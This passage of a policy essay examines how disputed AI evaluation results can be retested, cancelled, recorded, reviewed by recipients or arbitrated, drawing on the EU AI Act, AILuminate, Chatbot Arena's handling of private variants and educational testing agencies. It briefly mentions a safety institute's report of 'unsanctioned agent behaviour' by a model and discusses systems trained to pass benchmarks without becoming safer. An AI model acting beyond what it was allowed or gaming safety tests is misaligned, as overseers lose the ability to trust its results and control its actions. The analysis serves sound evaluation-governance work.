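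The evaluator can look for losses elsewhere by running regression checks, which repeat tests of other skills that the old version passed. These checks take more time and computing, and they also produce false alarms. If an unchanged model takes 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly showing a decline, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The evaluator should therefore repeat any test that shows a decline before reporting the decline. It can also choose tests to suit the repair. For example, it can test a model newly trained to refuse hacking requests on ordinary security work.

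The evaluator should keep a separate record for each version and never replace an old score with a new one. Kalkar and colleagues would have the record list the version, its components, the permitted uses, the safeguards and anything the evaluator left out. A change to any connected part of the system would require a review, even if the model stayed the same. Brundage and colleagues would state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. If the model changes every week, the finding could then be out of date most of the time. Brundage and colleagues propose combining continuous automated monitoring of the parts that change quickly with reviews after major changes and periodic in-depth assessments of the parts that change slowly, such as governance.

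### How existing rules treat a changed model

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal procedure. This procedure applies to high-risk AI systems that need an outside assessment, such as some facial recognition systems, but not to most disputes about chatbots or coding benchmarks. A notified body, an organisation designated to carry out these assessments, examines the system before it goes on the market.

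The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the procedure. The provider, usually the developer, submits its technical documentation and declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body. This stops providers from applying to several bodies at once and choosing the most lenient. The notified body can ask for more evidence, require further tests or run its own. If the system does not comply, the body must refuse a certificate and give detailed reasons.

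If a system is refused because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again, and the refusal must explain what was wrong with the data. The new application concerns the retrained system and does not reopen the first decision. A provider that thinks the refusal was wrong would need an appeal, which Annex VII does not provide.

Where relevant, the notified body can get full access to the training and test data, which gives it an advantage over most AI evaluators. It can look at the new data instead of inferring from a new score that the provider has fixed the problem, and it could also check whether the provider had trained the system on the test.

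After certification, the provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance. The body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. In most voluntary evaluations, by contrast, the developer decides whether a change is important enough to report.

The EU's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act leaves Annex VII unchanged, according to the text on EUR-Lex, but changes two other annexes and adds a new one. The duties for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. For products with their own assessment procedures, such as medical devices, the amended Act's list of applicable rules still includes the rule about retraining but not the one about later changes, so those changes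 presumably fall under other provisions or the law for the product.

The amendment could also discourage some repairs. High-risk systems already on the market when the new duties begin are generally exempt from them, unless their design later changes significantly. A provider might therefore decide not to retrain an old system to fix a reported problem, because doing so could end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

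It is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a European think tank, notes that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on "substantial modification", a related term for changes that can trigger new requirements. The guidelines would be more useful if they distinguished a narrow safety repair from a change that gives a system new abilities.

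#### AILuminate's rule on untested systems

Under AILuminate's simpler rule, a developer may advertise a result only for a system with the same weights, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and safety features as the one tested. If the developer changes only the system prompt, it must clearly present the system as untested until the system is retested.

This rule is strict but reasonable, since a few sentences in a system prompt can change which requests a model refuses. A company that revises its prompt every week may find the rule difficult to follow. The company could resubmit the system after each change, but frequent retests would expose more of the hidden test prompts. It might do better to advertise the result with its date and keep the tested version available to customers who need it.

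AILuminate also discourages changes that raise the score without making the system correspondingly safer. For example, a developer is not allowed to study the benchmark's hazard categories and train its system to refuse questions about them. This rule addresses one of the main ways a remediation retest can mislead, though it may be hard to tell such training from a sincere but clumsy attempt to make the system safer.

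MLCommons can check compliance by technical means and periodic declarations from developers. It can restrict the use of its trademarks, publish a correction or permanently ban a system, even for an accidental violation. A permanent ban seems too severe for an honest mistake, such as an advertisement that stayed online after an update. A public correction would usually be enough to protect customers.

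#### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025 shows why such a rule is useful. The variant of one model, Maverick, that earned a ranking on Chatbot Arena was not the one Meta had released. A customer who chose Maverick because of its rank would have been using a model that the Arena's voters had not judged.

The same confusion can follow a remediation retest if a developer repairs one variant, passes the test and sells another under the same name, though in this case there was no retest and nobody had to dispute a score. Singh and colleagues note that the Arena did not guarantee that a ranked version matched the one available to the public. They also found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in a single month before the release.

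AILuminate's rule would have required Meta to describe the released model as untested. The Arena could also have listed the two variants separately and left the released one unranked until it had enough votes of its own. An evaluator that offers remediation retests can do the equivalent by recording the exact version that passed and checking later that customers are getting it.

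## Cancelling a result and refunding the fee

The two sides can also end a dispute by withdrawing the result, so that nobody has to decide whether the score was right. This suits a student who wants to move on. It may suit a developer even better, because it can retrain its model, have it tested again and publish only the score it prefers.

### Cancellation in educational testing

When ETS cancels a score it has already reported for Georgia's teacher tests, it tells the recipients, but it gives them the reason only if the test taker allows it. Cancelling the score does not mean that ETS has found her guilty of anything. According to ETS's *Scoring Policies* for these tests, she may first get the chance to cancel the score voluntarily.

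A test taker might accept an offer to cancel her score even if she earned it. The review ends at once, she doesn't risk failing a retest, and she may get her fee back. If she can sit the exam again before her applications are due, she may lose little. But she gives up a score that may be genuine, and a college may still infer that she cheated.

New York law guarantees a refund to a test taker who chooses cancellation, but ETS Global's *Score Validity* page says that candidates for its tests will not get their fees back if ETS cancels their scores. *More on TOEFL and GRE Score Cancelations*, a post on the TOEFL Resources blog, reports that people tested outside the United States seem to get no appeal, voucher or refund. This may not hold generally, because the post relies on a change in ETS's wording and a couple of complaints.

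A test taker in Georgia can also cancel her own scores when nobody has questioned them. According to ETS's *Canceling Your Scores*, she gets no refund, cannot have the scores reinstated and must wait at least 30 days to retake the test. She can no longer cancel once she chooses to have her scores reported, and ETS sends her the scores only if she makes that choice, so she apparently has to decide without seeing them. She may know that the exam went badly, but she cannot collect several scores and keep the best.

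### Refunds for a faulty service

A refund can also compensate a customer for a mistake, regardless of whether she deserved her score. The CAIA Association, which examines investment professionals, charges candidates $100 to add up their marks again by hand, without re-grading the answers. If the reported score was wrong, it corrects the score and returns the fee.

The candidate therefore ends up with a correct score and has paid nothing to expose the error, whereas a cancellation with a refund leaves her without a score. CAIA refunds only the review fee, not the exam fee. It also allows no remedies for scoring errors beyond those it lists, presumably to rule out larger claims, such as one for a lost job.

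The College Board was more generous in March 2025, when its software submitted some students' SATs too early. Applerouth (2025) reports that these students would get a full refund and a voucher for a future test. After pressure from various groups, the College Board also let them see their scores before deciding whether to keep them or take a make-up test two weeks after the original date.

### What a refund is worth to a developer

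A refund covers very little of what a developer loses from a wrong result. Suppose an evaluator charges $300,000 and wrongly reports that a model is dangerous. The developer postpones the release by two weeks and loses $1 million a day. The refund covers about 2% of the $14 million loss.

A contract could make the evaluator pay for the whole loss, but this could bankrupt a small non-profit and would make any evaluator nervous about reporting bad news. Like CAIA, an evaluator will probably want to limit its liability. A quick public correction and a free repeat of the test would usually help the developer more than the money.

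The reason for the refund matters more than its size. If the contract returns the fee whenever the developer rejects the result, the evaluator earns its $300,000 only if the developer accepts the result. AEF-1 and Illinois's audit law both forbid making payment depend on the outcome. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A refund on demand would make shopping cheaper, since the company would pay only for the report it liked.

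A refund for a proven error is compatible with the evaluator's independence, because the evaluator keeps its fee for any finding it reached properly. But the rule can still bias the evaluator toward leniency, because developers rarely report mistakes that helped them, so it would mostly lose money for being too harsh. To prevent this, the contract should require a refund for serious errors in either direction, including those found by the evaluator itself, a recipient or a second evaluator. Someone other than the developer and the evaluator should decide whether there was an error.

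If an error favoured the developer, refunding the fee to it would be an odd reward, so the money should go elsewhere, perhaps towards a new test. If a pooled fund paid for the evaluation, the refund should always go to the fund. The developer never paid the fee, so a refund would be a windfall and would give it a reason to look for faults. If the developer spent its own money, for example on computing for a run that the evaluator botched, the contract can reimburse that cost separately.

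### Withdrawing an AI result

To cancel an AI result, an evaluator would have to mark the report as withdrawn, remove the score from any ranking and tell the recipients. Unlike a testing agency, which sends out scores itself, an AI evaluator often does not know who the recipients are, because the developer may have quoted the result in advertisements, sales contracts and documents for investors. The contract should therefore require the developer to stop using a cancelled result and to notify the customers who received it from the developer.

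An AI evaluator also has less reason than ETS to keep the grounds for a cancellation secret. ETS protects the privacy of individuals, often young, whose reputations could suffer from mere suspicion. A company has trade secrets, but it has no comparable claim to hide that its model may have seen the test questions. Recipients need to know the general reason for a cancellation. A server fault doesn't reflect badly on the model, but leaked questions might lead them to check the developer's other scores.

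### Keeping the best of several results

Every score depends partly on luck, so if a developer tests several variants of a model, cancels the disappointing results and publishes the highest, the published score will tend to overstate that variant's ability. The table shows the average overstatement when the variants are equally good and each gets fresh questions. It uses the standard error of 3.5 points from the earlier example, in which a model answered 46% of 200 questions correctly.

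| Number of tests | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Average excess in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.5 |

A developer with five variants whose true score is 46% can therefore expect to publish about 50%. On a hazard test, where it may prefer a low score, it could publish the lowest of the five, about 42%. Even if every test was run perfectly, the published score is misleading because readers don't know about the other four.

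The effect is smaller if every variant gets the same questions, because much of the luck comes from which questions the evaluator chose. If only 24 of the 200 answers vary from run to run, the best of five scores is about 1.4 points too high on average.

Even one chance to cancel helps a test taker who has seen her score. Suppose she knows her true level and replaces her first score with a second one whenever the first falls below it. On average, her final score will be about 0.4 standard errors too high, or 1.4 points on the 200-question test. The students whose SATs ended early had a similar choice, though most of them probably gained less because they didn't know their true levels exactly. ETS avoids this problem in Georgia by making test takers choose before they see their scores.

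Choosing the best variant is reasonable, because variants do differ in quality. Suppose their real abilities also vary, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The best of five scores will then average 5.8 points above the group's true mean, and about half of that gap will be real, so the developer has found a better model but overstated how good it is. To correct this, the evaluator can test the chosen variant once more on fresh questions and publish only the new score.

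### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, examined this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, using records of two million head-to-head contests between January 2024 and April 2025 that covered 243 models from 42 developers. Developers could test unreleased variants under false names, see the scores and leave the weaker variants unpublished. In effect, they could cancel a result on request even if nobody doubted the score.

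The researchers counted the private variants by sampling contests on the site from January to March 2025. They found 27 from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images, for a total of 43.

They also tested the benefit of choosing the better of two scores. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model that had performed similarly in their internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests, and a 17-point lead about 52%.

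The paper's simulation is less convincing because Singh and colleagues write in one place that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points to the best score, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50.

Arena, which runs the ranking, objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers chose to include. In its own analysis, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as it had the capacity for and that Arena's policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

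Arena's figure seems plausible. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a rating is about six points, so the best of 50 equal variants would be rated about 14 points too high. That is far less than 100 points, though it could still change the order of closely ranked models.

Arena replied that the two scores for the identical copies agreed within their margins of error. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can choose between two scores benefits from this error. The experiment does exaggerate the typical benefit, since taking the higher of two scores with margins of roughly 20 points each would add about six points on average.

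Arena also argued that helping developers find their best model is good. New votes will gradually remove the effect of luck from that model's score, but they will not correct for a variant that appeals more to Arena's voters than to other users. This difference in appeal may explain part of the 38-point gap between the two larger versions. Whether it is a fault depends on what a customer needs. The voters' taste may suit a company that needs a pleasant chatbot but not one that needs accurate legal summaries.

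#### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score, but Arena did not promise this. It said that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel before release, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

By September 2025 LMArena, as Arena was then called, had adopted a rule that was broader in one respect, because it treated the score of any model first tested anonymously as preliminary, however many variants the developer had tried. But the rule replaced the 2,000 votes with "enough fresh votes", which is harder for outsiders to check.

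By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* included a stricter rule for public models. Once a test begins, Arena will not pause or stop it and will release the score at the end. To address the confusion over Llama 4, Arena also requires a developer that wants a score listed shortly before a model's release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again.

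The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. It also still lets a developer test several variants of an unreleased model, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant early. Developers can therefore no longer cancel results for public models, but they can for unreleased ones, where they do most of their choosing between variants. Readers of the ranking can see that a score is preliminary, but not how many variants the developer tested before choosing that model.

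Arena continually collects new votes, which can correct a lucky score. An evaluator with 200 fixed questions has no such source of new data, so a lucky score stays published until somebody pays for another test.

### Results that a developer should not be able to cancel

A developer should not be able to cancel the result of a compulsory audit. The law requires the audit for the benefit of other people, and a developer with a right to cancel could keep ordering audits until it got a result it liked. If the auditor made a mistake, it should issue a corrected report and keep the original on file.

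The same applies to a finding that a model is dangerous. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can help someone attack a water system, and the developer offers to pay the full fee if the evaluator withdraws the report. The evaluator should refuse, because the model would still be as dangerous and the report's recipients would know less about it. If the developer has evidence of an error, the evaluator can mark the finding as disputed and arrange a confirmatory retest. The evaluator can also send sensitive details to the government and leave them out of the public version.

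The evaluator must still be free to withdraw a reassuring result, for instance if a low hazard score turns out to reflect only the model's safeguards. Worrying results would then be harder to cancel than reassuring ones, and a safe model may sometimes keep an undeserved warning for a while. This seems acceptable if the evaluator has a frozen copy of the model and can retest it quickly.

### Refusing the next test

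A developer that cannot cancel an unwelcome result may decline to be tested again. Where testing is voluntary, the developer needs no grounds to decline, and there is no new score to dispute. A developer may also refuse testing in retaliation for an unflattering report, as Bak-Coleman feared.

A case in September 2026 at first looked like a possible example. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to Britain's AI Security Institute. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of Anthropic's models. The institute had recently published a post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by an earlier model, Mythos 5.

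The timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation, and there is a better explanation. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said clearly that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg.

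Some doubt remains. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official calling the request "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, within days of the launch of Mythos 5.1. The American authorities may have already finished with Astra or applied the policy inconsistently, or Anthropic may have had its own reasons. Semafor also reported that Anthropic had promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, so Anthropic was not avoiding all outside scrutiny. Nothing in these reports shows that it disputed a British result.

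In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he did not list them all, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. The institute depends on voluntary agreements, and Narayan accepted that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

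Whatever the motive, the institute could not insist on a test. An evaluator can reduce this risk with a contract that covers several releases, so that the developer cannot leave after the first bad report. It can also publish a list of the models that developers refused to let it test, with any reasons they gave. A developer that refused would then lose some credibility, and recipients would not take the lack of a bad report as a sign that the model had done well.

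### A public record of cancelled tests

An evaluator can allow cancellation and still prevent most of the abuse by keeping a public record. It registers each official test before running it and never deletes the entry. If it later cancels the result, it adds the general reason, who asked for the cancellation and whether they had seen the score. When the developer publishes a later score on the same test, the evaluator shows the number of earlier attempts beside it. A reader who sees "50%, best of five" can then work out that the model's true score may be only about 46%.

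The evaluator should not publish a cancelled score if the run was faulty or the questions had leaked, because the score could mislead people. If the result was cancelled merely because the developer disliked it, the evaluator has no good reason to hide the score.

The record could reveal that a company is working on an unreleased model, so the evaluator may have to delay an entry until the release, or for a fixed period such as six months if the company abandons the model. Readers may also treat any cancellation as a sign of cheating, as colleges are said to do with cancelled exam scores. That would unfairly hurt a developer whose test failed because of the evaluator's server. Stating the reason clearly should help, although the evaluator and developer may then argue about the wording.

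More seriously, the record may discourage developers from testing early, when they can still fix what the evaluator finds. A company that expects every poor score to stay on its record may wait until it is confident, or build its own imitation of the test and try variants of its system there, where nobody counts the attempts. Unrecorded practice tests on separate questions would reduce the incentive to wait, but not the incentive to build an imitation. Because a developer can hire several evaluators, the count of attempts is reliable only if the evaluators share a register.

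## Letting recipients review the disputed result

The people who rely on a result may not need the evaluator and the developer to agree about it. ETS lets some test takers ask a university or agency to read the evidence against a questioned score and decide for itself whether to use the score. ETS offered this to Eileen Scott, among other options.

ETS explains the procedure in its 2017 booklet for teacher-licensing candidates. The test taker authorises ETS to send out its Score Review Summary, a file containing the questioned scores and ETS's reasons for doubting them. The recipient must first agree to accept the file and keep it confidential. ETS cancels the scores before it sends the file, and tells every recipient that it has done so.

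The test taker can then have her score accepted without persuading ETS that it is valid. A university that has interviewed her and seen her coursework may be satisfied that she earned the score, even if another university isn't. But she takes a serious risk, because ETS won't provide anyone with a further record of the scores after it cancels them. If the university refuses to read the file, as ETS warns some recipients do, she has given up her score for nothing. Reading the file takes time and some knowledge of the evidence, and the university becomes responsible for the decision.

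Some of the programmes that ETS runs for a particular client do not offer this option. In some of these, the client decides whether to cancel the score, so a separate review by the client would add little. ETS also omits the option from a list of possible remedies for its TOEFL and GRE tests, as quoted by TOEFL Resources.

An AI evaluator can offer the same kind of review without cancelling the result first, by marking it as disputed and giving recipients the file. New York law protects test takers by forbidding an agency to give recipients confidential information during an investigation without the test taker's permission, according to the New York State Senate's *Due process* page. A developer with the same power to withhold permission could release the file only to customers it expected to take its side, so the evaluator should not let the developer choose who reads it. The contract should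 state in advance that everyone who received the original result can see a suitable version of the file.

### What the file must contain

To judge the result independently, a recipient needs:

- the model's answer to each question and the mark it received;
- the exact version of the model and the settings for the test;
- the evaluator's reasoning, including its reply to the objection;
- the developer's objection, with the evidence for it.

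ETS's booklet treats the test taker's own evidence as separate from the Score Review Summary and does not say that recipients receive that evidence. If the file sent to recipients of an AI evaluation left out the developer's evidence, they would see only the evaluator's side.

How much detail a recipient needs depends on what it is deciding. A regulator deciding whether a developer broke a rule needs almost everything, including answers that would be dangerous to publish, because it may have to defend its decision in court. If the alleged breach happened in March, the file must identify the version and settings in use then. The regulator also needs the objection and the evaluator's reply in full.

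A business customer mostly wants to know how the model will do on its own work. Suppose a model gets 92 of 200 coding questions right, or 46%, and the developer objects that the test contains too many obsolete languages. A customer that works only in Python can look up the results for the 50 Python questions and may find that the model got 40 right, or 80%. That score has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, but the customer can see that the dispute hardly matters for its work. The customer also needs to know whether the evaluator tested the configuration it would buy, and why the evaluator rejected the objection.

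An insurer needs the number of trials, the number and severity of the failures, and a list of the runs that the developer disputes. It can calculate the failure rate with and without those runs, and use both sides' reasons to judge which rate is more likely. Suppose the rate is 2% if the evaluator is right and 0.5% if the developer is right, and the insurer thinks there is a 60% chance that the evaluator is right. It can price the policy for an expected rate of 1.4% without deciding who is right. It also needs the system's version and settings, so that the policy covers the system the evaluator tested.

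A benchmark's readers compare models, so they need the settings and marking rules used for each one. They also need the answers to the disputed questions, or at least a description of the alleged fault and the number of marks that depend on it. The objection and the reply should appear beside the score.

Few published results come with this much information. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database that had gathered more than 200,000 results in 31 formats by May 2026. On average across the formats, only 23% of entries included the temperature setting and 27% included the name of the service that ran the model. If every entry counts equally, 98% lacked the service's name. A recipient could not reconstruct the test from such records.

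### Who may see what

An evaluator can't give every recipient the whole file. Test questions lose their value if they leak, the developer's logs may reveal trade secrets, and a model's answers about pathogens may be dangerous in themselves. But if the developer decides what to remove, the parties will again argue over redactions.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that IVOs release their findings in tiers:

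| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The evaluated company and the body that oversees IVOs | The full report and record, including confidential material |
| A regulator or court, where the company must take corrective action | The full report and record, under the same security rules as the IVO |
| An arbitrator or expert panel | The parts that bear on its case |
| A developer, or a business that uses its model | Findings about its own system and responsibilities, without the other's secrets |
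| Standards bodies, certifiers and policymakers | Anonymous findings combined from many evaluations |
| The public | A statement of the evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations |

Evaluations for procurement or insurance would follow the same rule as those for a business that uses the model. This seems sensible, because a customer can usually judge whether a model suits its work without seeing the training data.

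The proposal needs some changes to work well for disputed findings. A regulator gets the full record when corrective action is needed, but the dispute may be about whether it is needed. Kalkar and colleagues also want unresolved issues to stay visible in the assessment record, but the public does not receive that record, and the proposal does not expressly require the public statement to mention an objection. An added sentence in the public statement could explain what the developer disputes and why, usually without revealing anything secret.

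An objection is harder to review when it depends on secret evidence. A developer may say that its logs prove the evaluator wrong but refuse to show them to a customer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest "data vaults" that let evaluators inspect sensitive material but restrict what they can copy or keep. An insurer or a large customer could use them too. If the developer refuses even this, the recipient should treat the objection as unproven. Kalkar and colleagues similarly want IVOs to be able to report that the evidence is insufficient, so that a company cannot improve its result by withholding information.

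### A disputed entry in a public database

Under the rules of Every Eval Ever, nobody can change an entry once the maintainers have accepted it. The maintainers correct a small mistake by adding a new entry linked to the old one. If an entry rests on faulty data, they mark it as retracted but keep it, so that other researchers can still reproduce work that relied on it.

Batzner and colleagues had not yet faced a dispute over an entry when they wrote the paper, so they made up an example. A contributor copies results from a public ranking of AI agents. The developers of one agent object that the ranking used an outdated test program and that the current program gives lower scores. Another contributor wants to keep the entry because it records what the ranking published at the time.

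The maintainers keep the original entry and mark it as disputed, with a link to the discussion. They invite the developers to use the current program to submit a new run, which will appear as a separate entry. They record how they handled the dispute but do not decide which score is correct.

Developers would not usually complain that their own score was too high, though they might on a hazard test. The procedure would work the same way for a complaint that a score was too low.

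This procedure establishes what was published in the ranking and which program produced the score. It also prevents developers from erasing a score they dislike and the ranking's operators from hiding the developers' objection. But it doesn't establish whether the outdated program caused the difference, because the developers may have changed the agent since the first test, and they run the second test themselves. The database records whether a result came from the model's developer or an outsider, but readers still have to decide how much to trust it.

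Recipients can learn more if both entries include the individual answers. Suppose the agent passed 60 of 100 tasks with the old program and 52 with the new one. If the old program skipped a final check on all eight tasks the agent no longer passed, that probably explains the difference. If the old program checked them properly, the developers may have tested a different version of the agent, or the difference may be due to chance.

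Readers do not always need the answers to understand a disputed score. Evaluators have reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, because they used different testing programs. Every Eval Ever records both scores and the program used for each, so a reader can see why they differ without anyone having to rule on them.

### The case for releasing individual answers

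*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases (2026)* argues that evaluators should normally publish each question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score, whenever this is legal and ethical. It gives the example of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, on which newer models tend to score higher than older models did on MMLU. From the overall scores alone, nobody can tell whether the models became more capable or had seen the questions. To show that such releases are practical, the paper presents a repository of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

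Batzner and colleagues found stronger evidence for this when they reran three older models on 14 benchmarks and compared the answers with official records from HELM, a widely used testing program. On one benchmark, both runs had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but not one question was the same. A software update had reordered the data HELM sampled from. Anyone who matched the runs by ID number would have compared answers to different questions.

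A model called Pythia scored zero on a reasoning benchmark because the official record contained only blank answers. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which HELM treated as a signal to stop, discarding everything after it. From the overall score alone, the developer might have concluded that the model could not reason. The individual answers showed immediately that something was wrong, though the researchers had to look in HELM's more detailed files to find the cause.

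The main objection is that publishing questions lets developers train on them. The proposal for item-level releases describes this risk as manageable compared with the harm of relying on poorly supported claims. That argument is convincing for benchmarks whose questions are already public, but less so for a secret test or one about biological weapons. In those cases, the evaluator could give the answers to a few recipients in confidence and publish the harmless questions after retiring them.

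An evaluator can also show that two runs used the same questions without revealing them. Batzner and colleagues matched questions using cryptographic hashes computed from each question and its correct answer. A recipient could compare the hashes from the two runs, if it trusted the evaluator to compute them honestly. A mismatch would need an explanation, but a trivial change in wording could cause one.

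### Whether recipients can judge the file

Many recipients will lack the skill to check a disputed result themselves. Researchers had to rebuild an old software environment and rerun the program to trace the mismatched questions in HELM. A purchasing manager could not do this, and a small company could not easily afford to hire someone who can. Recipients are usually better at judging how much a fault would matter to them than at finding its cause, so the evaluator should also explain plainly what would change if the objection were right. An industry association could also hire one expert to read the file for all its members.

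Even a skilled recipient may not be able to get the information. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about the agency's own algorithm. When the state's auditor asked for this data, the agency failed to provide it completely, credibly and on time. A business that uses an AI model may be in a similar position, so its contract should give it the right to see the review file before any dispute begins.

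Another objection is that recipients who read the same file may reach different decisions, but such differences are often reasonable. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) draws on the view in educational measurement that a test is valid or invalid only for a particular interpretation and use of its scores. A benchmark result may be good evidence about similar questions but poor evidence about open-ended professional work.

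Recipients also have different amounts to lose. Suppose a hospital and an advertising agency both think there is a 30% chance that a disputed finding of unreliability is right. The hospital would save $1 million by using the model but lose $10 million if the finding is right. Its expected loss of $3 million is more than it would save, so it should not use the model. The agency would save $50,000 but lose $100,000 if the finding is right. Its expected loss of $30,000 is less than it would save, so it should use the model. Forcing them to make the same decision would make one of them worse off.

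Inconsistent conclusions are harder to defend when recipients apply the same rule. If two public bodies read the same file and only one finds that a developer broke the law, the developer can fairly complain. A single binding decision is better in such cases.

Recipients may also react to the word "disputed" without reading the file. Some will take it as a sign that the model failed, and others will use it as an excuse to ignore an inconvenient finding. If a developer can get the label just by asking, it will probably dispute every result it dislikes, and recipients will learn to ignore the label.

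The evaluator can reduce these problems by requiring a specific objection with some evidence, and by writing a specific label, such as "The developer says that safeguards were on in six of the 20 tasks. The evaluator has confirmed four and will decide on the others by 1 December." The evaluator should also show the score with and without the disputed tasks, and replace the label once it has decided. A good label will give recipients who don't read the file a fairer impression of the dispute.

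### When the file describes an older model

By the time a recipient reads the file, the developer may have retrained the model and withdrawn the version that the evaluator tested. A customer then has to ask whether the evidence applies to the version it would use.

Reynolds proposes a test for whether evidence from one study supports a claim about another situation. The two must match in five respects, or separate evidence must connect them. The table applies this test to a law firm that wants to use a model to review contracts.

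| What must match | In the disputed file | In the firm's planned use |
|---|---|---|
| System | The March version, without search | The September version, with a search tool |
| Cases | Short public contracts | Long contracts from the firm's clients |
| Conditions | No human review | A lawyer checks each answer |
| Outcome | The share of questions answered correctly | The share of contracts with an unnoticed error |
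| Period | March | The coming year |

The file would have been weak evidence for the firm even if the developer had not retrained the model, because retraining changes only one item in this table, the system. Kalkar and colleagues likewise say that a finding should not transfer automatically to a different workflow, group of customers or jurisdiction.

A new feature also may not have fixed the old problem. Reynolds cites sellers who advertised their legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) because the tools looked up real documents. A later study found hallucinations in answers to more than 17% of queries.

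If the evaluator has tested both versions on the same questions, the recipient can use the comparison to judge how much of the old evidence still applies. Otherwise, the firm could try the new version on a sample of its own contracts. This could make the old dispute irrelevant to its decision, because the firm would have direct evidence of how the new version performs on its own work. If the trial finds no serious errors in 100 contracts, the true rate of serious errors is probably below about 3%. The trial should include the lawyer's check, and someone else would then need to look for errors the lawyer missed.

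A small trial is much less useful for rare dangers. To show with similar confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses, the firm would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Few customers can do this, so they may have to rely on the old file. Retraining can hide an old danger or create a new one, so until someone has tested the new version, customers should assume that a serious danger remains but not that a reassuring result still holds.

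An insurer faces this question repeatedly, since the developer may change the model several times during one policy. The insurer could require the developer to report each change, and could limit cover to tested versions until it sees new evidence.

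## Arbitration, appeal panels and courts

If the evaluator and the developer cannot agree and recipients need a single answer, someone else has to decide. That may be a court, a panel of experts or an arbitrator (a private individual whose decision both sides have promised to accept).

### How an arbitration works

FSBPT's *Arbitration Policy of the Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy* sets out an unusually detailed procedure. FSBPT runs the national exam for physical therapists in the United States. An arbitration about that exam has six steps:

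1. The candidate agrees to arbitration when she registers. The agreement covers almost any complaint about the exam, including its questions, scoring and validity.
2. If she has a complaint, she has 30 days to ask FSBPT for a review. FSBPT replies within 15 days, and she can then request a call to try to settle the matter, without lawyers or experts.
3. If they do not settle, she applies to the American Arbitration Association, which appoints one arbitrator. This person must have no ties to either side, to FSBPT's competitors or to companies that prepare people for the exam.
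4. Both sides present their evidence by video call and, if the arbitrator allows it, question each other's witnesses.
5. The arbitrator decides which side the evidence favours and issues a written award within 30 days of the end of the proceedings.
6. A court can enforce the award. Under federal law it can set an award aside only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator who exceeded his powers. A mistake about the exam is not normally enough.

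The parties need to agree to arbitration before the test, because afterwards the side that likes the result has little reason to risk it.

The remedy the arbitrator can give depends on the candidate's complaint. If FSBPT marked an answer wrongly, the arbitrator can adjust her score. If the exam was unfair or defective, she can retake it for free. If FSBPT wrongly accused her of cheating, her score stands. An AI contract could copy these remedies, but it would have to specify that the free retest uses the frozen copy.

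FSBPT also protects its questions well. The candidate's lawyers and independent experts may read relevant questions and answers, but the candidate may not. The lawyers and experts normally read them at FSBPT's office with a staff member present, may not copy them, and must hand over their notes within ten days of the end of the case. An AI evaluator could set the same conditions for an outside expert inspecting disputed questions for the developer.

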